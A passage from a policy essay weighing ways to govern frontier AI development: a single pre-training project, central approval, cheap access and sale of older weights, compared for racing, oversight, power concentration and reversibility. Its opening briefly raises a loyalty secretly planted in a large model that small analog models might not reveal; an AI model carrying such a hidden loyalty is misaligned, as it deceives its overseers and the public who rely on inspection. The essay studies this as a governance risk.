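A milder rule would create less of this risk. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that large developers publish small "analog" models, distilled from their largest models and trained in a similar way. Outside researchers could use these to develop safety methods that might also work on the large models. But a small model would not let a rival catch up, and studying it might not reveal a loyalty planted only in the large one.

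The sale of weights is the hardest arrangement to undo, because the leader cannot take back a model it has already sold, even if it refuses to sell the next one. Buyers would also need the computing capacity to run the model. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips working together for its Kimi K3 model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which examines how countries can cope with losing access to foreign AI, recommends keeping both lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them.

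### How the four arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Racing | Oversight | Power | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training-only project | Ends the Western race in pre-training but not in post-training | One project to inspect, with no Western equal to compare it with | One supplier of every Western frontier model | Easy, and the companies could not quickly replace the supplier |
| Central approval | Slows the largest steps | Several developers to compare, but one body to capture | Spread out, unless the body favours one developer | Fairly easy, but several developers would remain |
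| Cheap access | Makes leading less profitable | Outsiders can test models but not look inside them | The public gets strong AI, but the leader controls it | Very easy |
| Sale of older weights | Makes leading less profitable | Rivals can examine older models from the inside | Limits the leader's advantage to about tenfold | Easy for future sales, impossible for past ones |

### Whether rules among several projects last longer

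Hadshar and Davidson object to relying on rules inside a single project mainly because such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A developer with close rivals has to sell good models to keep its customers, whereas a sole project would sell them only because a rule required it, and the people who made the rule could change it. Rivals can also expose a developer's misconduct without its managers' consent.

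This is a serious problem for the pre-training-only project. Joint control by several governments would require more people to agree before the rules changed, and two rival laboratories under one authority would improve the research, but neither would give the companies another supplier. Cheap access has the same weakness if the leader is so far ahead that its customers have no alternative.

But rules among several projects are also policies that can be reversed. A law with a 10% chance of repeal each year would have a 41% chance of being repealed within five years, however many developers it covered. Voluntary rules may be weaker still. A statement from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, and that none took meaningful steps to honour this. That is too harsh for late 2026, when OpenAI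 and Anthropic both reported holding back some training, though each company chose when to do so and can resume whenever it wants.

A rule has some extra protection when several developers are subject to it. A developer that obeys the rule loses business to one that cheats, so it has a reason to complain or sue. It may also want to keep a rule that holds its rivals back. But if the rule is expensive for all of them, they may lobby together to remove it. State laws could then help, because none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state rules.

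The greater difference is in which checks remain once the rules are gone. Several developers may start racing again, but they can still expose one another and compete for customers, whereas with a sole project there may be nobody left with the skill and computing power to resist it. This may offer little reassurance to someone who mainly fears a rushed and uncontrollable AI, because a few months of racing could cause a disaster that no later law could repair.

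Competition can also fade if one developer gets far enough ahead. Requiring developers to sell their model weights would help keep rivals close enough to compete, so the rule would support competition rather than replace it.

A government that chose a pre-training-only project could get some of this protection by funding a backup. A separate organisation, with its own chips and staff, could keep training models at a tenth of the project's scale. It would need secure funding and a legal right to expand if the project stopped supplying companies fairly. If the project cost $50 billion a year, the backup might cost about $5 billion, and much of that would seem wasted while the project was still supplying companies fairly.
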